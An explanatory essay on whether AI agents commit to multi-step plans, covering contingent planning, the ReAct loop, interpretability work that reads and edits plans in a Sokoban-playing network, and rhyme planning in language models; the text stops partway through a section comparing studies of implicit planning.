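# Do AI agents commit to multi-step plans in advance or decide step by step?

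## What it means for an agent to commit to a plan

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions and receives information from its surroundings along the way. Examples include household robots, coding assistants and programs that book travel on websites. An agent can choose all its actions before it starts, choose them one at a time, or plan several, carry them out and then revise the plan. Designers of automated planners have faced this choice for more than fifty years. Language models have made it harder to tell which approach an agent is using, because a model can write out a plan in ordinary words whether or not the plan determines its later actions.

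Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, describe the choice of how far ahead to plan as a trade-off between safety and efficiency. An agent that plans all the way to the goal by guessing about what it has not seen will attempt more actions that fail. One that plans only over what it has observed has to call the language model more often, which takes more time and money.

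### Plans, policies and loops

A *plan* is a representation of several future actions, or of a future result and the steps to reach it, that exists before the agent takes those actions. An explanation the agent produces afterwards is not a plan, and neither is a choice of only the next action.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. *Sequential Decisions*, a page of artint.info's online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of bringing an umbrella only if the forecast is for rain. A policy need not contain a plan. A thermostat, for example, has a policy but represents nothing about the future. A trained neural network also has a policy, since it turns each input into an action, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the network contains a plan.

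A *contingent plan* has branches, fixed in advance, for the different things the agent may observe. *Planning for Contingencies*, by Pryor and Collins, gives the example of a driver told to try one avenue and, if it is blocked, to use another. Their planning program, Cassandra, put explicit decision steps into its plans, at which the agent carrying out the plan picks a branch. The plans also included the earlier steps that gather the information needed for that choice. For example, to get a coin to lie heads up, the agent tosses it, looks, and turns it over only if it shows tails. Cassandra relied on the strong assumption that every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome were known in advance. A contingent plan has no branch for an outcome that the planner did not foresee.

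In *open-loop* execution, an agent carries out several actions without using new observations, while in *closed-loop* execution it chooses each action from the latest observation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the two by whether an action depends on the first observation alone or on the whole history up to that moment. *Replanning* means replacing the rest of a plan after new information arrives. Agents built on language models differ in how much of the plan they replace. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, sort earlier designs into those that adapt the next action, those that adjust the entire plan and those that do both.

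An agent is *committed* to a plan when an earlier choice controls its later actions and it does not reopen that choice at every step. An agent can have a plan without being committed to it, as when a person writes a shopping list and then buys whatever looks good in the store. The philosopher Michael Bratman made this resistance to reconsideration central to his theory of intention.

### An example with two doors

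Suppose an agent makes a first move and then has to open one of two doors, red or blue. One door has a reward of 10 behind it and the other has nothing. The reward is behind the red door with probability 0.7. After the first move, a signal shows which door has the reward.

An agent with a fixed plan ("make the first move, then open red") earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. An agent that waits for the signal and then decides always opens the door with the reward, so it earns 10 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for deliberating. Waiting is better when *c* is below 3.

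Decision theorists call the 3 the value of information. According to artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control*, this value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, and it sets an upper bound on what an imperfect version of the same information is worth. If the signal were correct only 80% of the time, an agent that followed it would earn 8, and the signal would be worth 1. At 70% it would be worth nothing, since following it earns no more than always opening red. The same reasoning applies if looking, rather than thinking, reduces what the agent earns. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* presents a learning algorithm for such cases, where an agent can earn more by taking several actions without looking.

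The contingent plan "make the first move, then open whichever door the signal indicates" also earns 10, and it leaves the agent nothing to deliberate about once the signal arrives. So an agent can decide in advance and still use new information. When the agent decides and what its decision depends on are separate questions, though the common contrast between a rigid planner and a flexible improviser conflates them. Contingent planning does take extra work, because the planner has to work out branches that the agent will never use. That work is easy to overlook in this small example, but with ten two-way signals in a row the planner has to provide for 1,024 possible histories, whereas an agent that decides as it goes faces ten decisions. Pryor and Collins called their implementation of Cassandra too slow for practical use.

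Replanning only when a plan fails can work better than following a fixed plan or deciding at every step. An agent can plan to open the red door and think again only if the signal contradicts that plan, which happens 30% of the time. If it loses nothing by noticing the contradiction, it earns 10 − 0.3*c* on average, where *c* is what it loses each time it thinks. This beats the fixed plan for any *c* below 10. With two doors the advantage is a bit artificial, because a signal that rules out red also shows that blue is correct. In a task with hundreds of possible actions, noticing that a plan has failed is usually much easier than finding a new one.

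A contingent plan can improve an agent's first move, which later replanning cannot do. Suppose the agent could instead take a safe option that pays 8 and ends the game. A planner that compares only fixed sequences scores "first move, then red" at 7, "first move, then blue" at 3 and the safe option at 8, so it takes the safe option and never reaches the signal that would have let it replan. A planner that can represent "first move, then open whichever door pays" scores that plan at 10 and makes the first move. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) make this point about planners that rerun after every observation, which still score only fixed continuations when choosing their first action.

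A test of the idea used a small simulated maze where a safe ending gives a reward of 0.33 and the correct goal gives 1. A cue reveals which of two places is the goal, and after visiting the cue the agent resumes from a random position. Planners with no incentive to seek information did not visit the cue. Planners that had the incentive but could not make later actions depend on later states could not use the cue to succeed reliably. Planners with both the incentive and that ability solved the maze.

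### Language models and the ReAct loop

An agent driven by a language model does much of its deciding in text. *Chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action. It may contain a plan, or only arithmetic or a description of the current state.

The *ReAct loop* joins this reasoning to action. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model repeatedly write a thought, issue one action and receive one observation. All of this stayed in the text that the model read at the next step. Formally, they added pieces of language to the agent's set of actions. A thought does not change the outside world or return an observation, and it affects only what the model produces later. In long household tasks, the model could choose when to write a thought rather than having to write one before every action.

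The ReAct experiments prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model of that period, with a few worked examples written by people. ReAct's loop of thoughts and actions beat pure chain of thought at checking factual claims against Wikipedia (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that require combining several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). The loop also had a failure of its own, in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. The reason for ReAct's successes is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, and reports that they did not come from interleaving thought with action. Choi and colleagues still used ReAct as a baseline in 2026.

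In ReAct, the model issues actions one at a time, so people often treat it as the model case of deciding step by step, but the agent may still have a plan. Yao and colleagues list creating and adjusting action plans among the uses of a thought, and the model can still read a plan from its first thought at the twentieth step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses the plain ReAct loop as its condition without a declared plan, and describes any planning there as having to emerge within the loop.

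### Why behaviour often cannot settle the question

If the red door always gave a reward of 10, the agent with a fixed plan and the agent that decided afresh would both open it, and an observer could not tell them apart. The same is true in any predictable world. Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) make this argument in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Looking at the next state can remove only the uncertainty the agent had about it. If each action has exactly one possible result, and the agent knows the current state and the rules, that uncertainty is zero. By induction it is zero for every later state too, so at least one optimal policy can look once at the start and then act without looking again.

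In a simulated grid of four rooms, an optimal agent lost nothing by looking only once as long as its moves always worked, as the argument predicts. Its losses grew as the chance of a random move increased. Errors in the agent's own model of the grid had a similar effect, so even when a world's rules are fixed, its predictability depends partly on how well the agent has learned them.

Language models show the same convergence. Huang and colleagues instructed three of them (Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) either to plan all the way to the goal, filling gaps with assumptions, or to plan only over observed facts. One of the tasks was to find a coin among nine rooms. When the models had the full map, the two strategies performed identically in most cases. When the researchers hid the connections between rooms, the agents that planned on assumptions had many more actions rejected,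 but they needed around 40% fewer model calls if they also had reliable statistics about the layout. Because the instructions fixed the strategy, the experiment is better evidence of how the strategies perform than of how a model plans without such instructions.

Testing an agent in an unpredictable environment helps show whether it has committed to a plan, but only to a limited extent. *VLCP* (2026) reports on a simulated robot arm controlled by programs that a model writes. The system completed 35.1% of its tasks when it could rewrite the program during an attempt, and 3.5% when it had to run one program to the end. This is strong evidence that the tasks require feedback, but little evidence about whether an agent that gets feedback keeps a plan between observations. If an agent in the door example switches to blue after the signal, it may have planned for that signal in advance, dropped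 its plan to open red, or had no plan. If it opens red although the signal indicated blue, it may be committed to its plan, or it may have failed to register the signal.

### Grades of evidence

Researchers can learn more by looking inside the network. When a neural network processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. In the door example, a researcher would record the activations at the first move of many games and train a probe to predict from them which door the agent will open later. If the probe succeeds on new games, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the later choice, such as a feature of the starting position that will lead to that choice anyway.

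A *causal intervention* addresses that weakness. The researcher changes the activations, say from the pattern that goes with red to the pattern that goes with blue, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the agent now opens blue. If the plan is written in text, the researcher can edit the text instead. Yao and colleagues point out that a person can redirect a ReAct agent by editing its thoughts.

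The evidence that an agent has committed to a plan therefore comes in three grades:

1. **Readable.** Researchers can read the plan from the network before the agent carries it out.
2. **Causal.** Changing the plan changes the behaviour in the way the change predicts.
3. **Persistent.** The plan goes on controlling behaviour when circumstances give the agent a reason to reconsider.

A network can pass the first two tests and fail the last if it computes the same plan from scratch at every step. Each new computation would be readable and would drive the next action, but the network would not be committed to the plan. Distinguishing commitment from recomputation requires giving the agent new information. Suppose that, instead of the decisive signal, the agent receives weak news that lowers the chance of the red door from 0.7 to 0.45. An agent that recomputes its plan switches to blue, for an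 expected 5.5 against 4.5. A committed agent may stay with red, which can be sensible if the burden of reconsidering outweighs the expected gain of 1. To rule out that the agent missed the news, a researcher can make the news stronger and see whether the agent eventually switches. An agent that never switches, whatever it learns, is hard to distinguish from one that is running open-loop.

The grades describe how well anyone knows that a plan is in control. We can mostly describe the planning itself by answering three questions: when does the plan form, where does the agent keep it between steps, and what makes the agent revise or drop it? The researchers built in the answers for the agents that Huang and colleagues told to plan all the way to the goal. The plan forms before the first action and is stored as a list of actions that the simulator runs through, and the agent revises or drops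 it when the simulator rejects one of them. If nobody instructed a network to plan, researchers need experiments to answer each question.

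## A Sokoban-playing network that stores its plan in memory

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, are permanent. In its general form the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. AI researchers use it to test planning because a careless early push can make a level impossible to finish many moves later.

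The board below is walled on all four sides and has one box (B) and one target (T). An arrow on a square shows which way the player will push the box off that square.

```
  Board          Route 1        Route 2
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
. B . . .      . ↓ . . .      . → → ↓ .
. . . . .      . ↓ . . .      . . . ↓ .
. . . T .      . → → T .      . . . T .
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
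```

On the first route, a third push down would ruin the level, because the box would lie against the bottom wall and the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it back up. An agent could avoid this mistake by planning the route or by following a rule of thumb, such as never pushing a box against a wall that has no target beside it. Following the rule would require no representation of the future.

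### A network with no planning module

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a neural network trained to play Sokoban by reward alone. "Model-free" means the designers supplied neither a model of what each action does nor a procedure for comparing sequences of actions. The network receives the board and outputs a move, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward. In a later copy of this set-up, the agent lost 0.1 points per step and gained 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

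The DRC's memory has the same shape as the board. In the version that later researchers examined, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, which makes 96 board-sized grids, called *channels*. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. In each run, called a *tick*, it updates the numbers at each square mainly from those at that square and its immediate neighbours. The memory carries over to the next move, so a DRC could store a plan there, though the design doesn't require it to.

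The first sign that the DRC might be planning was that it plays better when it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that six such "thinking steps" raised the share of medium-difficulty levels their network solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, and the share of hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%. The board does not change while the agent waits, so the gain must come from the extra computation.

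Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made this test more specific. They built levels in which the agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor. Doing so permanently blocks the way to another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half the levels, the network needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. A search that worked back along the corridor one stretch at a time would produce this pattern. But this evidence is only behavioural, and Bush and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that a complicated set of rules of thumb was imitating a planner.

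### Reading the plan from the network

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC on 250 million moves and looked for two pieces of information about every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which side it will come the next time.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, which way the next push will go.

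Both have five possible values, the four directions and "never". If the agent takes the first route on the board above, the box push direction is "down" for two squares, "right" for two more and "never" everywhere else. These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can fill them in until the game is over. If a probe predicts them correctly from the agent's memory early in a game, that memory contains information about the agent's future behaviour.

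The main probes were deliberately weak. Each had 160 adjustable parameters and took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at one square. The researchers trained them on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares on most boards are "never" squares, so a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used a score that weights all five classes equally. They compared the results with those of similar probes given the raw board instead of the network's memory.

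In all three layers, probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board. If a probe could work out the route from the board itself, its success would reveal nothing about the network, but these probes were too simple to do that. Letting the memory probes also read the eight surrounding squares hardly improved them, so the network seems to store what will happen at each square in that square's own place in memory. The decoded arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

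The paths are incomplete at first. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. The decoded plans predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. This measures how settled the plan is, since a bad plan carried out faithfully would also score well. But the network also solves more levels with extra time, so at least some of the changes must be improvements.

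In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. This could not work because the box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it to make the final push. A few ticks later, the plan had switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. The network also planned paths from boxes to targets on boards without an agent, although on some of these boards the plan later faded. The researchers built these boards by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often.

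### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into its memory. Training a probe produces a list of 32 numbers for each answer, such as "left" or "never". Each list is a direction in the memory that represents that answer. If the network uses the arrows, adding the list for "left" to the memory at a square should make the network treat that square as marked "left".

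They tried this on 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and on another 200 where it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on squares of the short route and an arrow on the first square of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size.

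| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe's directions | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly from one random list to another. With only two routes available, disrupting the short one may be enough to send the agent down the long one. Even so, the gap between the columns is large, particularly in the third layer. In the successful cases the researchers illustrate, the decoded plan also switched to the new route, so the agent seems to have changed its behaviour because its plan had changed.

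The experiment shows that the stored plan controls what the agent does, but not that the network would have kept to the new plan if the researchers had written it only once. They wrote the arrow only until the agent had used it, but they rewrote "never" on the short route before every move.

The network's training history supports the same conclusion as the interventions. Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout the first 50 million moves of training. The network began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could read both kinds of arrow well from its last layer.

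### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a different DRC with the same layout, trained for 2 billion steps, and found that they could read its plan without probes. Many of the 96 channels stand for a direction. A high value at a square in a "box down" channel means that the agent will push a box down from that square. They call these *path channels* and count 59 of them, of which 20 are for box movements, 10 are for the agent's own movements and 29 mix several directions.

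When Taufeeque and colleagues altered the box channels to make the agent take a different action, they succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe for box movements instead. For the agent's own movements, altering the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using a probe worked 20.7% of the time. The agent channels only matter when the agent is not pushing a box, which lowers both rates. The researchers say the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

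Because each path channel has a plain meaning, the researchers could look directly at the weights that connect the channels and work out how the network constructs a path. On the small board above, an idealised version of the process goes like this:

1. **Starting points.** The first layers detect the box and the target. They switch on "down" and "right" at the box's square, and also at the two squares from which one more push would put a box on the target.
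2. **Extension.** Small sets of weights, which the researchers call *plan extension kernels*, spread each path by a square at a time. "Down" at the box's square switches on "down" at the square below. At the target's end the spread runs in reverse, so "right" on the square just left of the target switches on "right" one square further left.
3. **Turns.** Weaker kernels connect one direction to another, and through them the downward path from the box joins the rightward path to the target. Because they are weaker, a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.
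4. **Selection.** Both routes are now complete, so "down" and "right" are both active at the box's square. The channels for different directions inhibit each other, and the stronger one shuts the other off. In the trained network a slight bias in the weights favours "down" and breaks the tie.

The extension kernels encode where a push moves a box, which is part of a model of the game. The network learned this part of the model on its own, because a path built without it would be useless.

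Suppose a wall stands on the square just left of the target. The first route then fails, because the box cannot make its last two moves to the right. The network gives the wall's square a negative value in the "right" channel, and the same kernels that extend paths spread this value back along the route towards the box. This weakens "down" at the box's square until it no longer suppresses "right", and the second route replaces the first. The network is backtracking, in a programmer's terms, but it needs no separate procedure, because it builds and removes paths with the same weights and only the sign of the spreading values differs.

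Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a larger board, 20 squares by 20. A path growing backward from the target hit a wall, shrank back to the last junction and grew in another direction. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the dead end remained and the network planned a path through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had disappeared next to a negative value. Forcing the value to be positive preserved the neighbouring part of the plan 85.1% of the time in channels that hold distant future moves, and 48.9% of the time in channels that hold imminent ones. The second figure is probably lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions, including in the competition between directions.

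Bush and colleagues had already suspected from the plans they decoded that the network searches forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. An analysis of the weights in a second network confirms this without relying on anyone's interpretation of a sequence of pictures.

### Whether the plan survives between moves

All of this is compatible with a network that makes a complete new plan before every move and then discards it. To test that possibility, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from earlier computation and let the network refill them using only the latest view of the board. If the network rebuilt its plan before each move anyway, the erasure should have little effect.

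Erasing the 59 path channels cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The network still solved some levels, so it can evidently replace part of a lost plan in the time it has before a move. But on levels of medium difficulty, it depends on earlier computation.

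The memory also keeps moves in order. Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, and one arrow per square cannot represent that. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate channels for roughly the next 10 steps and for steps 10 to 50. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel while the earlier push occupies the short-term channel and inhibits the later one from entering it. Once the agent has made the first push, the inhibition ends and the second push moves into the short-term channel. As the agent walks along its route, its new position cancels the steps it has just completed and leaves the rest of the old plan in place.

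Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents moves a few turns ahead and that its choice of the current move depends on them. Bush and colleagues describe this as evidence of look-ahead that leaves open whether the network can plan more generally. Unlike the Sokoban network, the chess network carries no activations from one move to the next, so it has to work out the continuation again from each new position and has no way to stick to an earlier plan.

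A rougher comparison comes from Sokoban itself, where Taufeeque and colleagues list results for a ResNet, a standard image-processing design that likewise starts afresh at each move. The ResNet solved 59.4% of the medium levels and 26.2% of the hard ones, while the DRC without thinking steps solved 76.6% and 42.8%. The two designs differ in more than memory, so the gap can't be attributed to memory alone. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet too, which suggests that a network can learn to plan in Sokoban without being able to store its plan between moves.

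### Whether a plan under constant revision is a commitment

The DRC's plan always remains open to revision, since the extension, selection and pruning described above continue at every tick of every move, whether or not anything has gone wrong. This doesn't rule out commitment, because the process can run continuously without reopening an earlier choice. Once the network has selected a direction at a square, that direction suppresses the alternatives. A new route then has to overcome an established one, which is harder than competing with it from an equal start.

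Two sets of observations suggest that this inertia is real. In the first, Bush and colleagues changed the board during play. When they added a wall that blocked the planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples, and in the other two the agent kept to its longer route. The researchers conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives.

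Many people likewise reconsider a plan when it becomes impossible, but often fail to when a better option appears. The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe would produce the same asymmetry without any marker for completed routes. A new wall adds a negative value that weakens the existing path. Removing a wall only takes away an obstacle, so the path through the gap still has to grow and then outcompete an existing path that is at full strength. Nobody has tested this explanation in Bush's network. A simpler explanation is that the network may not detect that a wall is gone, because it trained on boards whose walls never moved. Ten hand-built examples cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would vary how much shorter the new route is and check whether a large enough saving always makes the network switch.

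In the second observation, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial paths into the network's memory before play began on one level. The full routes were 13 and 7 squares long, and each partial path stopped two squares short of the target. The network completed both paths and then chose the longer one. When the researchers left the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter. So the network favours the route that connects first and most strongly, rather than comparing the lengths of finished routes. It normally picks short routes only because they take less time to draw. It can therefore choose a worse route if part of that route is already in memory. This comes closer to testing persistence than Bush's interventions did, because the researchers wrote the paths only once, but it covers a single level.

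Making the network's plans last longer also seems to make them harder to abandon. Training set the weights that maintain its memory to values that suited 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger boards the network fails because its paths fade before they connect. Taufeeque and colleagues found that multiplying these weights by 1.2 made the plans last longer. The network could then solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25, where before it had failed on anything above 15 by 15. But when they strengthened the weights further, the network could get stuck on a wrong path and lose its ability to backtrack.

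The DRC seems to commit to its plans in a weak sense. Its earlier choices persist and shape its later ones, sometimes for the worse. No one has found that it makes a separate decision about whether to reconsider. How firmly it holds a plan is a by-product of how strongly its channels compete.

### How far the finding extends

Sokoban is unusually well suited to planning. The agent sees the whole board and every move has a fixed result, so Krishna and colleagues' argument about predictable worlds applies directly. When the DRC revises its plan in an ordinary level, it is therefore usually finishing a calculation it didn't have time to complete before moving, rather than responding to new information. Taufeeque and colleagues mention earlier work in which the network often paused for a few steps before acting, and its plan changed faster during those pauses.

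An agent moving through a building it has never seen revises its plans for a different reason, and needs abilities that these experiments did not test. It may have to plan to look for something, or make a contingent plan, which the DRC's ordinary levels never require. Of these experiments, only those with moving walls changed the environment unexpectedly, and the DRC's behaviour was least consistent in them.

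The result looks solid within Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channel and kernel in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in DRCs with other arrangements of layers and ticks, and preliminary signs in a simplified version of Pac-Man.

Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026) tested whether a group of AI research agents could rediscover Bush and colleagues' results. The agents received a trained network, the game and the question of whether the network forms internal plans, but not the results or web access. Before the runs, Du and Chung had divided the results into 11 findings: four about what probes can read, four about how plans develop, and three about interventions. Over three runs, the agents recovered 8.33 findings on average, including nearly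 all the probing findings and around 60% of each of the other two groups. They did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

This is useful evidence that the probing results do not depend on one team's choices, but it is not a fully independent replication. Stephen Chung co-wrote both papers, and Du and Chung acknowledge that the agents' underlying models may have been trained on the original paper. The missing finding is only weak evidence against two-ended search, because Taufeeque and colleagues had already found that kind of search in the network's weights. Several criteria also give points for using a particular method, such as testing interventions on levels with one short and one long solution, so an agent could lose points for establishing the same fact in another way.

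Taufeeque and colleagues cannot fully explain even the DRC. The network sometimes leaves one box and works on another to save walking, but they cannot explain how it decides when to switch. They also could not identify why moving the agent by one square can change which plan the network chooses. They caution that other designs, including the transformers that underlie language models, may learn quite different algorithms.

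The DRC was also unusually easy to interpret. It processes every square in the same way and keeps a separate place in memory for each one, so the researchers could guess in advance that a plan would look like arrows on a map, and where in memory to look for each arrow. Most networks aren't laid out this way, so a failure to find a plan in one of them would be much harder to interpret.

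## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, running again on all the text so far to produce each one. This doesn't limit how far ahead its internal calculations can extend, so the model could settle on the end of a sentence before it starts writing it.

At every token, a language model computes several layers of activations. Components called *attention heads* let later tokens copy information from the activations at earlier ones, so a model could compute something at the end of one line that becomes useful only eight words later. A token's activations don't change once the model has computed them, so a language model can't keep rewriting a stored plan as the Sokoban network does. It can only read the old plan, ignore it, or form a new one at a later token.

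Rhyming couplets are a good place to look for advance planning because the form fixes roughly where the rhyming word must go and what it must sound like, while the words just before it leave many options open. Language models learn from text, so they have to work out which words sound alike without hearing them. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) attributes this ability to internal representations of sound.

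### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. The model's most likely reply was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line.

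To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's calculations using 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often stand for one recognisable concept. They then traced the causes of the word "rabbit" and found several important ones at the line break, before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

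The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers tested the result by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end on "habit" instead and wrote different words before it. The line lost its comparison with a starving animal and became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the model end on "green", which doesn't rhyme, by suppressing both candidates and switching on a feature from another poem. The same change had no effect at any other token.

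In a random sample of 25 poems, switching on the model's feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. For instance, the model followed a first line about the moon's gentle light with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the listed successes ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word.

This is causal evidence of a plan, but it is hard to tell how often Haiku plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Across all their work, the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

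### Planning forward and backward

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built a general definition from the rabbit example, which Ameisen had also worked on. A model engages in *latent planning* if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at some point after the next token.
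- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would satisfy the first condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

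Both conditions are causal, and an experiment with stories shows why they should be. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the request. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a request that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. Other tokens may have held enough information to make up for the swap. Still, the probe's success alone was poor evidence that the model had already chosen an animal and stored the choice at that token.

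Their clearest positive result concerns the choice between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion (14B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. All five were good at writing "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest never wrote "an". The 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and only the 14B model got "an" right more than 80% of the time.

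The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task, a model had to write "is" or "are" before giving the number of animals left. Small models did the subtraction correctly but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into features that promote "an". When the researchers switched off such planning features, the correct "an" became less likely. Making the features five times stronger helped models that had wrongly chosen "a", including the 4B and 8B models. Those models therefore seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because a model that writes "a" by default doesn't need a plan for it.

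When Hanna and Ameisen froze the features between "accountant" and "an", activating the first mostly stopped raising the chance of the second, so a direct association between the two words doesn't explain most of the effect. They also argue that the model isn't just treating "an accountant" as one long word, because the models plan in the same way for "is 1", which is much less plausible as a single unit. The result doesn't extend to every kind of agreement. When the model had to choose between "el" and "la" in Spanish, they found few planning features and their interventions had little effect.

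### Qwen-3 seldom plans far ahead in couplets

The same models planned much less when Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, and it copied the rhyme sound from there. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

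The researchers then replaced the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line with one from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, these lines should have led to it more often than the original lines did. But while the intervention was active, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both sets of lines.

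The 14B model sometimes planned for a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers switched on such features in the middle of simple children's stories, the models often produced the corresponding word. But even in the best case, only 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

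### Twenty-three planners or one?

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 1B to 32B parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with up to 70B parameters and found that only one, Gemma-3-27B, relied on rhyme information stored at the line break. Their measurements mostly agree, although their conclusions seem incompatible.

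Maar and colleagues used *steering*, which adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations. They averaged the activations for 85 first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token of a new couplet. Without steering, for example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the correct one.

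The researchers tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word without any sign that the text came from a poem. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme at close to the same rate. All 23 models also changed their use of "a" and "an" when the researchers steered them towards a different answer to a question.

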